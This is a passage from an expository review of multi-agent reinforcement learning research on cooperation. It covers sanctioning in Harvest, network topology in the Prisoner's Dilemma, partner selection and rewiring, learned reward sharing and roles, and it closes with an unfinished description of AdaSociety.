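In Harvest, Gao and Ventresca measured aggressiveness by counting how often each agent chose to fire its beam. Under neighbour preference, the best-connected agents fired least or second least early in training. Most of them then fired very often for a phase before settling at a lower level. The star's hub had a total count per phase, averaged over the runs, that rose from 1 to 503 and then fell to 19.

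By the end of every run on every five-agent network except the star, at least one of the best-connected agents was among the two most frequent shooters. This is unlikely to be luck, because the wheel has a single hub, and a randomly chosen agent would rank that high in all five runs only about 1% of the time.

The star's average of 19 hides two kinds of run.

| Runs | Hub | Average outer agent | All five agents |
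|---|---|---|---|
| **Two in which the hub fired most** | 37.0 | 13.5 | 91.0 |
| **Three in which the hub fired least** | 6.2 | 23.2 | 99.2 |

Gao and Ventresca conclude that in two runs the hub learned to sanction agents that were depleting the apples. They write that in the other three it failed to learn this and the outer agents fired at one another indiscriminately, which led to the lowest collective return of any network. In their appendix, however, the network of nine agents has the lowest average return, 27, so their comparison of networks presumably covers only groups of five.

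The table can be read less dramatically, as showing mainly a change in who fired, since the total amount of firing was almost the same in both kinds of run. Even in the two runs with a sanctioning hub, one outer agent averaged 28, more than it averaged in the other three. The link with collective return is also weak evidence with only five runs. Even if the two hub runs earned more than each of the other three, a pair chosen at random from the five would be the top two earners one time in ten.

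It is also unclear how firing could benefit the hub. The hub values every other agent's reward fully, so each hit lowers its relational reward by 51, its own loss of 1 plus the target's loss of 50. A hit would benefit the hub only if it saved the group more than 51 apples. An outer agent, by contrast, loses only 1 by hitting another outer agent. The benefit to the hub would also have to come within the same episode, for instance because the target leaves the patch, since ordinary learners get no credit for changing how others learn during training. It isn't surprising that most hubs on the star failed to find a policy in which firing helped.

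An envious agent learns to police much more easily than the star's hub does. Hughes and colleagues penalised agents for falling behind the others, and in Harvest one such agent out of five was enough to keep the apples growing. A successful hit is itself rewarding for that agent because it narrows the gap, whereas the hub suffers along with its target. The policing was wasteful because the group lost a large part of its apples' value to fines. Still, the result shows that one agent with a beam can change how a group harvests without caring about the others' welfare.

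### Whom the beam hit

Whether a shot is a sanction depends on whom an agent fires at and what the target was doing. Gao and Ventresca's appendix lists the data they collected for each agent: individual reward, reward derived from its relations, apples collected, and the numbers of firing and cleaning actions. The list does not include who was hit, or whether a shot hit anyone. In Hughes and colleagues' version of the game, whose settings they followed, an agent loses no reward for a shot that misses. A high firing count could therefore be mostly misses by an agent that has little else to do, because it gains reward when other agents collect apples.

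Gao and Ventresca inferred the purpose of the firing from the count, the agents' rewards and the care network. The risk is that similar counts can get opposite labels depending on whose reward the shooter was trained on, as happened with triangle preference. In the House, one clique member typically fired about 20 times by the researchers' summed measure, while its fellow members averaged about 5. Gao and Ventresca call this *altruistic punishment*, which means accepting a loss to penalise someone for the benefit of others. The agents outside the clique also averaged about 20, but the researchers attribute their firing to selfish competition.

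The clique member may well have been protecting the apples, but it would also have an incentive to hit an outsider who harvested with restraint. Hitting an outsider lowers its own reward by only 1, and if that outsider then stays away, more apples are left for the clique. An agent favouring its own group would hit different targets from one punishing over-harvesters, so only a record of the targets could show which it was doing.

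It is also unclear how often the agents fired. The paper defines aggressiveness as the number of shots per episode, but its totals are sums over a whole stage of training. In its plots of the final stage under triangle and central-agent preference, the scale ends at 0.15. If this is the number of shots per episode, these agents fired at most about once in seven episodes. Rare firing could mean that the threat alone kept order, or that the agents had almost stopped using the beam and the remaining shots came from random exploration.

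In *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020) trained agents in a game where eating a forbidden berry changed the colour an agent appeared to others. They counted hits on rule-breakers separately from hits on innocent agents. Hits on innocent agents fell quickly at first, but when only one berry was forbidden, some populations later went back to firing at everybody. APlain count of shots would not have distinguished this firing from enforcement. These agents had an easier task than the star's hub, since the game marked the offenders and gave a net reward of 15 for hitting one.

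In *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games*, Tang, Kong and colleagues (2026) tested which players a trained agent would punish by placing it among scripted players that always cooperated, always defected or acted at random. At first it often punished the defectors and random players and spared the cooperators, but it punished less when the punished players didn't change their behaviour. The agent had a separate network trained to recognise which actions by others would harm it. When the researchers replaced that network with an untrained one, the group's reward fell from 24.6 to 0.01 in a coin-collecting game and from 439 to 61 in a foraging game. They also found that just giving standard independent learners a punishment action often fails to produce cooperation.

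These results make the missing record more serious, because punishing the wrong agents can be useless or harmful. In their theoretical argument, Hughes and colleagues had to assume that defectors are hit more often than others. They suggested this might happen because avoiding the policing agent may itself amount to restraint in Harvest, and because policing agents may spare one another for fear of retaliation. Both reasons are plausible, but confirming the assumption would still require a count of which agents were hit.

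The two runs in which the hub fired often would be a good place to start. One could put each trained hub on a map with two scripted agents, one that strips patches bare and one that always leaves some apples, and record which agent the hub hits. One could also disable the hub's beam and let the other agents continue learning. If the hub had been protecting the apples, the apples should begin to disappear. It would make sense to ask whether the sanctioning amounts to a norm only after such a test.

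## Who plays with whom: cooperation on interaction graphs

Each agent on an interaction graph trains on its own reward alone and can play only with its neighbours, unlike in Gao and Ventresca's care networks. If agents on an interaction graph cooperate, they do so because of how their neighbours respond to them.

### Thirty-two learners on three hundred graphs

In *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation* (August 2026), Son, Hailes and Musolesi trained 32 agents on the Prisoner's Dilemma. Cooperating costs an agent 1 and gives its partner 5, as in the earlier example of care weights. The researchers shifted and rescaled the payoffs so that two cooperators get 0.2 each, two defectors get −0.2 each, and a defector facing a cooperator gets 0.3 while the cooperator gets −0.3.

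In every round, each agent plays a randomly chosen neighbour. It sees only that neighbour's last action, which may have been against a different agent, and then cooperates or defects. Each agent has its own neural network and learns by Q-learning, with a discount factor of 0.99, for 100,000 rounds.

The researchers generated 100 graphs of each of three types and measured how often games in the last 100 rounds ended in mutual defection. They related this to the average path length, the mean number of steps on the shortest route between two agents.

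| Graph type | How it is built | Mutual defection |
|---|---|---|
| **Erdős–Rényi** | Every pair of agents gets a tie with the same probability | Above 80% in all but one graph with paths under 2.5 |
| **Watts–Strogatz (small world)** | Agents on a ring have ties to their four nearest neighbours, then some ties move to random places | Below 60% with paths over 3.5, reaching over 90% with paths under 3 |
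| **Barabási–Albert** | Agents join one by one and prefer to form ties with agents that already have many | At most 60% with paths over 3, above 80% in many graphs with paths under 2.5 |

Density had a similar effect. Most Erdős–Rényi graphs with a tie probability above 0.2 ended in complete mutual defection. A probability of 0.2 gives each of the 32 agents about six neighbours. The researchers drew the probabilities evenly from 0.1 to 1, so only about 11 of the 100 graphs should fall below 0.2. Defection also rose with the number of ties in the Barabási–Albert graphs, which cover the sparse range better because they average between two and seven neighbours per agent.

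### What a retaliating neighbour is worth

An agent that sees only its opponent's last action has four possible rules: always cooperate, always defect, copy that action, or do the opposite. An agent that copies, which Son and colleagues call a *retaliator*, behaves like a tit-for-tat player. It is the only one of the four that gives a selfish opponent a reason to cooperate.

The table shows an agent's total discounted reward against a permanent tit-for-tat partner.

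| Agent's behaviour | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Always cooperates** | 20 | 0.25 |
| **Alternates** | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| **Always defects** | −19.5 | 0.25 |

A patient agent, with a discount factor of 0.99, does far better by cooperating, because 0.2 per game adds up to 0.2 / (1 − 0.99) = 20. A defector gets 0.3 once and −0.2 in every later game. At a discount factor of 0.2, later games count for so little that cooperating and defecting earn the same total.

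The researchers use this to explain the effect of density. An agent with many neighbours often changes opponents, and its next opponent may follow a different rule. It therefore plays shorter runs of games against retaliators, which they compare to a lower discount factor.

An agent's next opponent sees its last action, whoever that opponent is. Defecting raises the agent's payoff by 0.1 immediately but lowers it by 0.5 in the next game if the new opponent is a retaliator. If a share q of its games are against retaliators, the agent does better by cooperating when 0.99 × 0.5q > 0.1, so q must be above about 0.2. If all their neighbours retaliate, an agent with thirty neighbours has as much reason to cooperate as an agent with three.

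Graph density matters when retaliators are rare. If an agent meets its neighbours equally often, one retaliator is enough to support cooperation when the agent has up to four neighbours, but an agent with ties to all 31 others needs seven. A few retaliators could support cooperation in part of a sparse graph but have little influence in a dense one. It is less certain whether the agents learn this, because they don't see their own last action and so can't directly connect an opponent's defection with what they did before.

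### Path length or clustering?

Son and colleagues attribute the differences among the small-world graphs to path length. When one agent starts to defect, its neighbours adapt first, so defection should reach the whole population sooner if paths are short. Density can't explain these differences, because rewiring leaves the average number of neighbours at four.

But rewiring also reduces *clustering*, the share of pairs of an agent's neighbours that are tied to each other. On the original ring, the average path is about 4.4 steps and clustering is one half. After complete rewiring, the average path is under 3 steps and clustering is about one tenth. Some agents also end up with more neighbours than others. The researchers didn't measure clustering, so their results could equally mean that cooperation failed because tightly knit groups had broken up. Retaliators can keep cooperating with one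 another in such a group, but they meet more defectors when they are scattered across the graph.

Iyer and Killingback (2016), in *Evolution of Cooperation in Social Dilemmas on Complex Networks*, compared several graph properties in simulations of evolving populations, including clustering and the mean and variance of the number of neighbours. A study of learning agents could make a similar comparison by giving every agent four neighbours and varying path length and clustering separately.

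A January 2026 experiment comes close to isolating the effect of path length on cooperation. In *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Weng and Lee (2026) had 900 agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma with all their neighbours at every step. Each agent had four neighbours, either on a square grid whose edges wrap around or on a random graph. The average path is 15 steps on the grid and about 6 on the random graph. Clustering is almost the same, since the grid has no triangles and the random graph has very few. Cooperation was also almost the same on both graphs.

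This is evidence against path length as a general cause of defection. It doesn't rule out that cause for Son and colleagues' agents, however, because Weng and Lee's 900 agents all used one policy, so a change in that policy reaches every agent at once and doesn't have to spread from neighbour to neighbour.

On the small-world graph, by contrast, there was little cooperation at any setting. Weng and Lee attribute this to the graph's long-range ties, but their random graph also has many of these and produced as much cooperation as the grid. The cause may be technical, because the policy takes exactly four neighbours' actions as input, and rewiring normally leaves some agents with more neighbours and others with fewer. The paper's abstract also says that random networks eliminate cooperation, which contradicts the paper's own comparison.

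### Exploration under a shared policy

Weng and Lee's paper is mainly about *exploration*, which means trying actions that currently look worse in case they turn out better. Their agents choose at random but favour the action with the higher estimated value. A setting called the temperature, which falls during training, controls how strongly they favour it. All 900 agents' experience trains one shared network, which is common because it needs less data than training a separate network for each agent.

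Weng and Lee varied the average temperature and the gain from defecting, with 30 runs per setting. Cooperation fell as either increased. The network's value estimates remained stable, so training hadn't broken down, but the difference between its estimates for cooperating and defecting shrank towards zero.

They trace this to a lack of information. An agent sees its neighbours' last actions and its own, but not how far training has progressed. Four cooperating neighbours might indicate stable cooperation early in training but only temporary noise among defectors later, and the network has to give both cases the same values. When the researchers added the current temperature and a signal of training progress to the input, cooperation no longer declined as exploration increased. Adding only one helped over part of the range at most.

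They also split the population into ten random groups, each with its own network, and present this as a remedy. The groups' cooperation withstood a larger gain from defecting at high exploration than at moderate exploration. But the groups cooperated much less from the start, so the researchers set the limit for collapse at 15 per cent cooperation for them and 55 per cent for the single network. Splitting the population may have made cooperation less sensitive to exploration, but it also lowered the level of cooperation.

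### Choosing a partner and recognising it

On a complete graph, where each agent has 31 possible opponents, random matching should lead to mutual defection. Son and colleagues found that cooperation could survive there if agents chose their own partners. They gave each agent a second network that picks an opponent based on what the other 31 did recently. Partner choice changes who plays with whom without changing the graph, unlike in experiments where agents make and break ties.

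An agent saw a candidate's last one, five or ten actions, depending on the version. Each history length had one version with a code that identified the opponent and one without. Each of the six versions had 20 runs of 200,000 rounds.

Without the code, the length of the record did not significantly affect the final level of mutual cooperation. However, when the agents saw one action, cooperation spread within the first 50,000 rounds. When they saw five or ten, it rose, gave way to exploitation and then to mutual defection, and recovered to a peak only around round 100,000.

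The delay arises because a longer record helps defectors tell retaliators from unconditional cooperators. If a defector sees only an agent's last action, and that action was to cooperate, the agent could be either type. Over ten actions, a retaliator's record will probably include some defections, because it has punished other agents. Defectors can then avoid retaliators and exploit unconditional cooperators until enough of those have learned to retaliate.

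Adding the identity code reduced mutual cooperation most when agents saw only one past action. Mutual cooperation then rose to about 40 per cent of games before falling below 30 per cent by the end. When agents saw five or ten past actions, it ended above 50 per cent, and the confidence intervals overlapped with those of the versions without the code.

Son and colleagues argue that recognising a cheat makes cooperation harder because it gives defectors the easier learning task. Nobody chooses to play a defector, so a defector meets only the partners it picks, and it can profit by learning to defect against a single victim. Many agents choose to play a cooperator, and it has to learn separately to retaliate against each one that exploits it. When agents can see a longer record of past play, they can respond to an opponent's behaviour without learning about each individual.

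Two features of the design limit what this experiment shows about identity. The agents received the code both when choosing a partner and when playing, so the results don't show which use did the harm. In the earlier partner-selection study on which the experiment was based, agents had implicit information about identity only when choosing, and cooperation emerged, which suggests that the harm came from using it in play. The code was also a binary number. Agents 12 and 13 appear as 01100 and 01101, so a network may at first treat them as similar although they have nothing in common. Giving each agent a separate input would show how much of the difficulty came from the binary encoding.

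### Agents that copy their neighbours

In most older models of cooperation on graphs, agents don't learn from reward. They start as cooperators or defectors and copy neighbours that do well. In 2005, Santos and Pacheco found that cooperation thrived in such models on *scale-free* networks, where a few hubs have many ties and most agents have few. Barabási–Albert graphs are the standard example.

Cimini and Sánchez (2014), in *Learning dynamics explains human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma on networks*, attribute the effect to hubs. A hub plays more games than its neighbours and collects more reward, so the neighbours tend to copy it, and a stable group of cooperators can form around a cooperating hub. If agents sometimes copy a worse neighbour by mistake, the group breaks up. *Participation costs dismiss the advantage of heterogeneous networks in evolution of cooperation* reports that the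 effect also depends on low participation costs, since an agent with many ties incurs the cost many times. Q-learners never see how much a hub earns, so they have no reason to imitate it.

For graphs in general, Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues (2006), in *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation*, derived a well-known condition. A cooperator pays c for each of its k neighbours, and each neighbour receives b. At every step, one randomly chosen individual dies, and its neighbours compete to fill the place with a copy of themselves. Their chances depend on their rewards, though only slightly, an assumption known as weak selection. In a large population, selection then favours cooperation if

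b/c > k.

Copies appear next to their originals, so cooperators tend to live near other cooperators. When a cooperator and a defector compete for the same empty place, the cooperator therefore has, on average, one more cooperating neighbour than the defector. That extra neighbour provides a benefit b, while cooperating with all k neighbours costs kc, so the cooperator earns more if b > kc.

The condition resembles the threshold for care weights, where an agent that puts a weight w on its partner's reward cooperates if wb > c. Here 1/k takes the place of w. The agents put no weight on each other's rewards, but the graph affects selection as if each gave its neighbours' rewards a weight of 1/k. Ohtsuki and colleagues draw the parallel with Hamilton's rule in biology, where the genetic relatedness between two animals takes the place of w.

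The condition changes with the way agents replace or copy one another, even on the same graph.

| How behaviour spreads | Ring (k = 2) | Four neighbours | General condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Neighbours compete for a dead agent's place** | b/c > 2 | b/c > 4 | b/c > k |
| **An agent keeps its behaviour or copies a neighbour, in proportion to reward** | b/c > 4 | b/c > 6 | b/c > k + 2 |
| **A successful agent replaces a random neighbour** | Never | Never | Never |

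In the last case, a cooperator competes directly with a neighbouring defector. The cooperator's extra cooperating neighbour no longer gives it an advantage, because the defector has the cooperator itself as a neighbour.

Son and colleagues' payoffs have b/c = 5, so the rule b/c > k would predict cooperation when agents have fewer than five neighbours. This prediction agrees quite well with their results on density. Agents averaged more than five neighbours in the Barabási–Albert graphs where defection was common, and in the Erdős–Rényi graphs with a tie probability above 0.2. The earlier calculation for retaliators gives nearly the same limit, since one retaliator among k neighbours is enough if k < 0.99 × b/c.

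The rule fails on the small-world graphs. They all average four neighbours, so b/c > k predicts cooperation on all of them and b/c > k + 2 predicts it on none, but the measured rate of mutual defection ranged from below 60 to above 90 per cent. The rule's agreement with the density results may also be a coincidence, because the researchers tested only one ratio of benefit to cost. Repeating the experiment at b/c = 10 would show whether the limit rises to about ten neighbours.

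### People on networks

Experiments with people have given conflicting answers. *Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma* (Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues, 2012) reports an experiment with 625 people on a square grid, where each had four neighbours, and another 604 on a network where the number of neighbours ranged from 2 to 16. In each round, everyone chose a single action to play against all their neighbours. Cooperation fell from about 60 to about 30 per cent over 51 rounds on both networks, and the two curves were nearly identical.

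The players could see their neighbours' earnings, but those earnings didn't predict the players' next moves. Players who had just cooperated were more likely to cooperate again if many of their neighbours had also cooperated, while those who had just defected were likely to defect again whatever their neighbours did. Researchers call this pattern *moody conditional cooperation*. Earlier that year, *Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity* (Gracia-Lázaro, 2012) had predicted from such behaviour that very different networks would produce the same level of cooperation.

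Rand, Nowak and colleagues (2014) suspected that most earlier experiments had used the wrong payoffs, so they tested the condition b/c > k directly in *Static network structure can stabilize human cooperation*. In a laboratory, 109 students played 50 rounds on a ring with b/c = 6 and k = 2. Cooperation remained stable when neighbours stayed the same and declined when the researchers shuffled positions every round.

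They then recruited 1,163 people online for a 15-round game and tested all nine combinations of the ratio b/c and the number of neighbours k, with each set to 2, 4 or 6. Cooperation stabilised in the second half of the game where b/c was greater than k and kept falling elsewhere. Cooperators formed clusters only where b/c was greater than k. Since a high ratio might encourage cooperation on any network, the researchers also controlled for the ratio itself. The difference in final-round cooperation was then only narrowly significant (p = 0.047), but the evidence for clustering remained strong.

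Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues' experiment is still a problem for the rule. Its payoffs are equivalent to a benefit-to-cost ratio of 5.67, well above the average number of neighbours on either network, yet cooperation declined. Rand and colleagues reply that each network was tested only once, so the 1,229 players provide only two independent observations. They also suggest that the players, who were high-school students, may have experimented more than adults would.

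A player who experiments by suddenly defecting inside a cooperative cluster can break it up. In Rand and colleagues' online games with b/c > k, people surrounded by cooperators switched from cooperating to defecting 5.1 per cent of the time. According to the theory, that rate raises the benefit-to-cost ratio required for cooperation from 4 to 4.99 for players with four neighbours, and a higher rate could raise it above 5.67. Exploration may have disrupted cooperation among Weng and Lee's agents in the same way. Those agents had four neighbours and a ratio of 5 in the comparison of graphs, and they cooperated less as exploration increased.

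### One graph, several ways of learning

Cimini and Sánchez asked what kind of learning could produce the moody behaviour seen in people. They gave each simulated player three numbers that set its probability of cooperating, depending on its own last action and its neighbours'. The players then revised these numbers in different ways on a grid, on a scale-free network, and in a population that mixed at random after every round.

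When players copied successful neighbours, the outcome generally depended on the graph. Random mixing often led to complete defection, while some ways of copying preserved cooperation on the scale-free network or the grid. When players instead chose the best response to their neighbours' last moves, everyone ended up defecting on every graph.

The graph made no difference to one kind of reinforcement learner either, but these players kept cooperating about 30 per cent of the time. They repeated actions whose payoff met their aspiration level and avoided actions whose payoff fell below it. Their cooperation rate matches the human level in Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues' experiment, and their three parameters settled near values estimated from people. The match isn't independent confirmation, since Cimini and Sánchez were looking for the rule that best matched such experiments.

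Son and colleagues' agents also learned from their own reward, yet their cooperation varied greatly with the graph. At least two differences from Cimini and Sánchez's players could help explain this. Son and colleagues' agents estimate future rewards instead of comparing the latest payoff with an aspiration, and they play one neighbour at a time instead of all at once.

Whether the graph matters can depend on a single setting, the payoff players aspire to. The 30 per cent result holds when this aspiration lies between the payoffs for mutual defection and mutual cooperation. When it is below the payoff for mutual defection, cooperation can survive in clusters on a fixed network but disappears when the population mixes at random.

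## Relations that agents form or change themselves

An agent on a fixed graph can retaliate against a defecting neighbour but can't leave. People can leave, look for a better partner, or agree in advance how to split the proceeds. Researchers have given learning agents similar options by letting them learn how much reward to share, which partners to keep and which groups to join. The designer still fixes part of the arrangement, and that part often explains much of the result.

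### Learning how much to share

Yi, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Share in Multi-Agent RL*, gave each agent two policies. A high-level policy decides what fraction of its reward the agent keeps and what fraction it gives each neighbour. A low-level policy chooses the agent's actions in the environment. The fractions add up to 1. If g_ij is the share that agent i gives agent j, agent i trains on

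r̄_i = Σ_j g_ji r_j.

In terms of care weights, w_ij = g_ji.

Suppose that each of three agents keeps 0.6 of its reward and gives 0.2 to each of the others. Agent 1 cleans a river and earns nothing, while agents 2 and 3 pick five apples each. Agent 1's relational reward is 0.6 × 0 + 0.2 × 5 + 0.2 × 5 = 2, and the other two get 4 each. Learning then proceeds as follows:

1. Each agent's high-level policy looks at the current situation and sets the shares.
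2. Each low-level policy sees the shares its agent will receive and picks an action.
3. The environment pays the individual rewards, and the agents divide them according to the shares.
4. The low-level policies change so as to raise their own agents' relational rewards.
5. The high-level policies change so as to raise the total reward of all agents, and the cycle repeats.

In the example, sharing leaves the total at 10 because the fractions add up to 1. The agents' own value estimates therefore sum to an estimate of the group's success, and the high-level policies can learn from these estimates without a central controller.

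Yi and colleagues tested the method in three settings. The first was a corridor with a goal in the middle and one at each end. If both agents went for the middle goal, which was nearer, they collided and only one got the reward of 1. If they went to opposite ends, each got a reward of 1. The agents learned to do this after one of them began by giving all its reward to the other. The giver then had nothing to gain by rushing to the middle, and the receiver was training on the sum of both rewards.

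In the second setting, Jungle, 20 agents searched for 12 food items. An agent earned a reward of 1 for eating and 2 for attacking another agent, and each attack reduced the victim's reward by 4. An agent could share information with the three agents closest to it, so its neighbours changed as it moved. In the third setting, each agent controlled the traffic lights at one junction.

| | Learned shares | Fixed shares | No sharing | Estimated limit |
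|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Jungle: reward per step** | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.95 |
| **36 simulated junctions: red lights per junction** | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| **33 junctions in Shenzhen: red lights per junction** | 1.71 | 1.94 | 2.02 | 1.50 |

By a rough calculation for Jungle, if each agent keeps a share s of its reward and divides the rest equally among three neighbours, attacking one of them adds 2s to the attacker's relational reward and subtracts 4(1 − s)/3, so attacking lowers that reward when s is below 0.4. An agent with no neighbour in reach has no reason to share this much, which may be why shares that adapt to the situation did better than fixed ones. In the traffic simulation, most junctions kept less of their reward during the two rush periods, and least during the heavier one.

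The method doesn't show that selfish agents would choose to share. The designer trains the high-level policies on the group's total reward, so the part of each agent that decides about sharing is never selfish. The designer also decides who counts as a neighbour. The corridor is symmetric, so nothing in the game determines which agent becomes the giver. The published learning curves cover five runs, but they show rewards and not who gave to whom, so it's unclear from them whether the same relations form each time.

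### Shares that define roles

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Roles with Emergent Social Value Orientations*, used learned shares to divide labour. In their method, RESVO, an agent's orientation is the row of shares it receives, such as 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 for agent 1 in the example above. Unlike a fixed social value orientation, this row can change during training. It also describes the agent's role and is an input to the agent's policy.

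The sharing rule learns from the agent's own individual reward:

1. The agents play with their current policies and shares.
2. Each agent updates its policy to raise its relational reward.
3. The agents play again with the updated policies.
4. Each agent checks how its individual reward changed and adjusts the shares it gives, taking into account how they affected the others' learning in step 2.

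In the example, agent 2 might raise the share it gives agent 1 from 0.2 to 0.3. Agent 1's relational reward from cleaning then rises from 2 to 2.5, so it has more reason to clean. If this lets agent 2 pick more apples in the next round, agent 2 learns to keep the higher share. Ordinary learners get no credit for such effects on others.

Li and colleagues, however, train the sharing rule using the reward an agent earns before giving any away, so giving does not in itself lower the score. An agent can give a cleaner half the value of its apples and keep the same score, as long as it picks no fewer apples, whereas a person who pays a cleaner has less money afterwards.

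The designer also sets a number k, which Li and colleagues describe as the theoretically optimal number of roles. Training penalises a matrix of shares whose rank differs from k. The rank is the smallest number of row patterns that can be combined to produce every row. If one agent's row is 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 and another's is 0.3, 0.1, 0.1, the two rows follow one pattern because the second is half the first. But k isn't quite the number of roles, since two patterns can produce many different mixtures. The penalty also discourages ordinary selfishness when k is smaller than the number of agents. Ten agents that each keep all their reward have a matrix of rank 10, so setting k to 2 penalises them even before they play.

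In a small two-agent version of Cleanup, one agent learned to clean and the other to pick apples and share the reward. With Learning to Share, neither agent cleaned much. In a larger version with ten agents, RESVO earned about twice as much across ten training runs as LIO, an earlier method in which agents learn to pay one another incentives. RESVO performed about as well when k was 3 or 4 as when it was 2, but clearly worse at 1 and 9. Adding the role mechanism to Learning to Share improved its results, which suggests that its earlier failure came from unstable roles more than from sharing itself.

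The results of a third game are harder to interpret. One of three agents could earn 10 by leaving through a door, but only if the other two pulled a lever, and every move carried a penalty of 1. Agents trained with RESVO settled into the roles of one door-opener and two lever-pullers. During training, the lever-pullers gave reward to the door-opener, contrary to what one would expect, and sharing almost stopped once the roles had formed. Li and colleagues suggest that this sharing fixed the door-opener's role first. But lever-pullers receive only penalties, so it isn't clear what reward they had to give.

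Li and colleagues also counted how often each of the ten agents became a cleaner across the ten runs. The cleaners changed less from run to run with RESVO than with LIO. This is surprising, because agents with the same abilities should be interchangeable, so chance should decide who cleans, as it did in Gao and Ventresca's cliques. Something must have set the agents apart in every run, perhaps fixed starting positions, since an agent that always starts near the river will find cleaning first. Shuffling the positions would show whether the learned relations or the map produced the regularity. Li and colleagues point out that permanent roles may be unfair to agents that receive low individual rewards, and that flexible roles may work better when the task changes.

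### Leaving a bad partner

Agents can also change an interaction graph by *rewiring*, or dropping one partner and forming a tie with another. Weng and Lee (2025), in *Q-Learning—Driven Adaptive Rewiring for Cooperative Control in Heterogeneous Networks*, trained up to 100,000 agents to play the Prisoner's Dilemma on networks with a few hubs and an average of four neighbours per agent. Two cooperators get 1 each and two defectors get 0. A defector facing a cooperator gets 1 + D, and the cooperator gets −D. Cooperating therefore lowers an agent's own payoff by D and raises its partner's by 1 + D. At D = 0.18, the partner gains about 6.6 times what the cooperator loses, which makes the dilemma milder than on Son and colleagues' fixed graphs, where the ratio was 5.

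An agent keeps a separate set of value estimates for each neighbour, so it can cooperate with one and defect against another. From its last game with each neighbour, it remembers only how many of the two players cooperated. Every so often, an agent that cooperated while its neighbour defected can drop that neighbour, and it uses a second set of estimates to decide whether to do so. An agent that cooperates more than half the time then looks for another cooperator, while a defector looks for another defector.

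The main experiment had 50,000 agents, 10 million rounds and 30 runs per setting. Weng and Lee varied D and the number of rounds between chances to rewire.

| Rounds between chances | Regime | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | Permissive | Above 90% for most values of D up to about 0.18, then gradually lower |
| **100** | Intermediate | Much lower, especially when D is above 0.15 |
| **10,000** | Patient | Partly recovers at low D but stays low in harsher dilemmas |

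When agents can rewire in every round, they escape exploiters quickly, and cooperators form clusters around cooperating hubs. When they can rewire only every 100 rounds, agents with few neighbours are the most likely to get stuck with defectors. Weng and Lee attribute the partial recovery at intervals of 10,000 rounds to patience, as hubs slowly accumulate good partners. The number of chances to rewire also differs, from 100,000 per agent in the first regime to ten in the last over a run of 100,000 rounds. Weng and Lee write in the abstract that the regimes shade into one another without a sharp transition, but in the discussion they refer to "genuine phase transitions". The gradual decline in the permissive regime fits the abstract better.

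To test how much of the cooperation came from learning, Weng and Lee replaced parts of the mechanism at D = 0.18. In one version, agents dropped partners at random, with a probability of 0.1, and always looked for a cooperator. When they could rewire every round, almost everyone cooperated, so the designer's rule for finding new partners was enough without agents learning whom to leave. In another version, agents learned when to leave but picked new partners at random, and cooperation was high except for a dip at 100 rounds. Learning when to leave seems to matter most when chances to rewire are scarce. When agents both learned when to leave and looked for cooperators, cooperation stayed above 80 per cent at every interval, which is hard to reconcile with the sharp fall in the main experiment.

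Weng and Lee's sample of learned values is also puzzling.

| Last game | Cooperate | Defect | Drop partner | Keep partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Both defected** | 0.31 | 0.60 | 0.14 | 0.92 |
| **One cooperated** | 0.22 | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| **Both cooperated** | 0.15 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.28 |

An agent with these values would always defect, stay with defectors and prefer to leave cooperators, so a population of such agents could not reach 90 per cent cooperation. Swapping the labels within each pair of columns gives an agent that always cooperates, leaves defectors and stays with cooperators, so the labels may be the wrong way round.

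### Why agents must differ for partner choice to work

Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026), in *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection*, worked out mathematically when leaving a partner promotes cooperation among learners. They studied *out-for-tat*, a rule under which two agents stay together only if both cooperated. Otherwise, the agent gets a new partner at random. Suppose an agent gains b when its partner cooperates and c when it defects itself. Over two rounds, the advantage of cooperating is

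bV − 2c,

where V is the variance of the agents' probabilities of cooperating. If all agents are equally likely to cooperate, V is 0, and leaving a partner only brings another just like it. V is highest, at 0.25, when half the agents always cooperate and half always defect. Even then, b must be more than eight times c (the paper gives four times, but the formula implies eight). Longer relationships relax this requirement because a good partner is worth more.

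The opposite rule, under which only two defectors stay together, gives the same advantage over two rounds. A defector then risks getting stuck with another defector, while a cooperator always gets a new partner. If agents always stay or always switch, the average dynamics lead to pure defection.

Random differences in learning can create the variation that partner choice needs. In simulations with b = 3 and c = 0.1, this variation, V, had to exceed 0.067. It started at only 0.05, but a cooperating group still formed alongside a defecting one. Russell and colleagues also started a population in which every agent cooperated half the time. The agents stayed too similar when the learning rate was low, but at a higher rate their random experiences made them differ enough that a cooperating group could form.

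The theory also suggests that the same rule can lead to different long-run distributions of behaviour, depending on the starting population and the learning rate. Russell and colleagues averaged 30 simulations of 1,000 agents. The average matched the predicted distribution well, but it shows little about how much individual runs differed.

Here the designer imposes the rule for leaving. This may not be necessary, since Russell and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which agents learned their own rules for choosing partners and adopted out-for-tat to avoid exploitation. Son and colleagues' agents also learned to choose their opponents, though the graph connecting them stayed complete.

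### Groups, contracts and bargaining in AdaSociety

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2024) built *AdaSociety*, an environment in which agents can change whose reward they share and what they know. Agents collect resources on a grid and craft them into more valuable ones. A tie lets one agent see what another sees, and an agent that joins a group gets a share of the group's reward. Ties can run one way, so an agent can give information without receiving any.

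The agents need one another because their abilities differ. In the easy task, carpenters can make hammers but hold only one at a time. Miners can't make hammers but can store many, and each hammer is worth twice as much to a miner as to a carpenter. The best plan is for carpenters to make hammers and put them down for miners to pick up, but a carpenter has reason to do this only if it shares in the miners' reward. In the hard task, carpenters make hammers and miners make torches, and each needs the other's tool to gather further resources.

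Three of the environment's mini-games give agents increasing control over their relations:

- In *Social Structure*, agents have no choice. The designer assigns unequal groups at first, separate groups at step 30 and overlapping groups at step 60.
- In *Contract*, agents take turns choosing a group before work begins. Members then divide all rewards equally.
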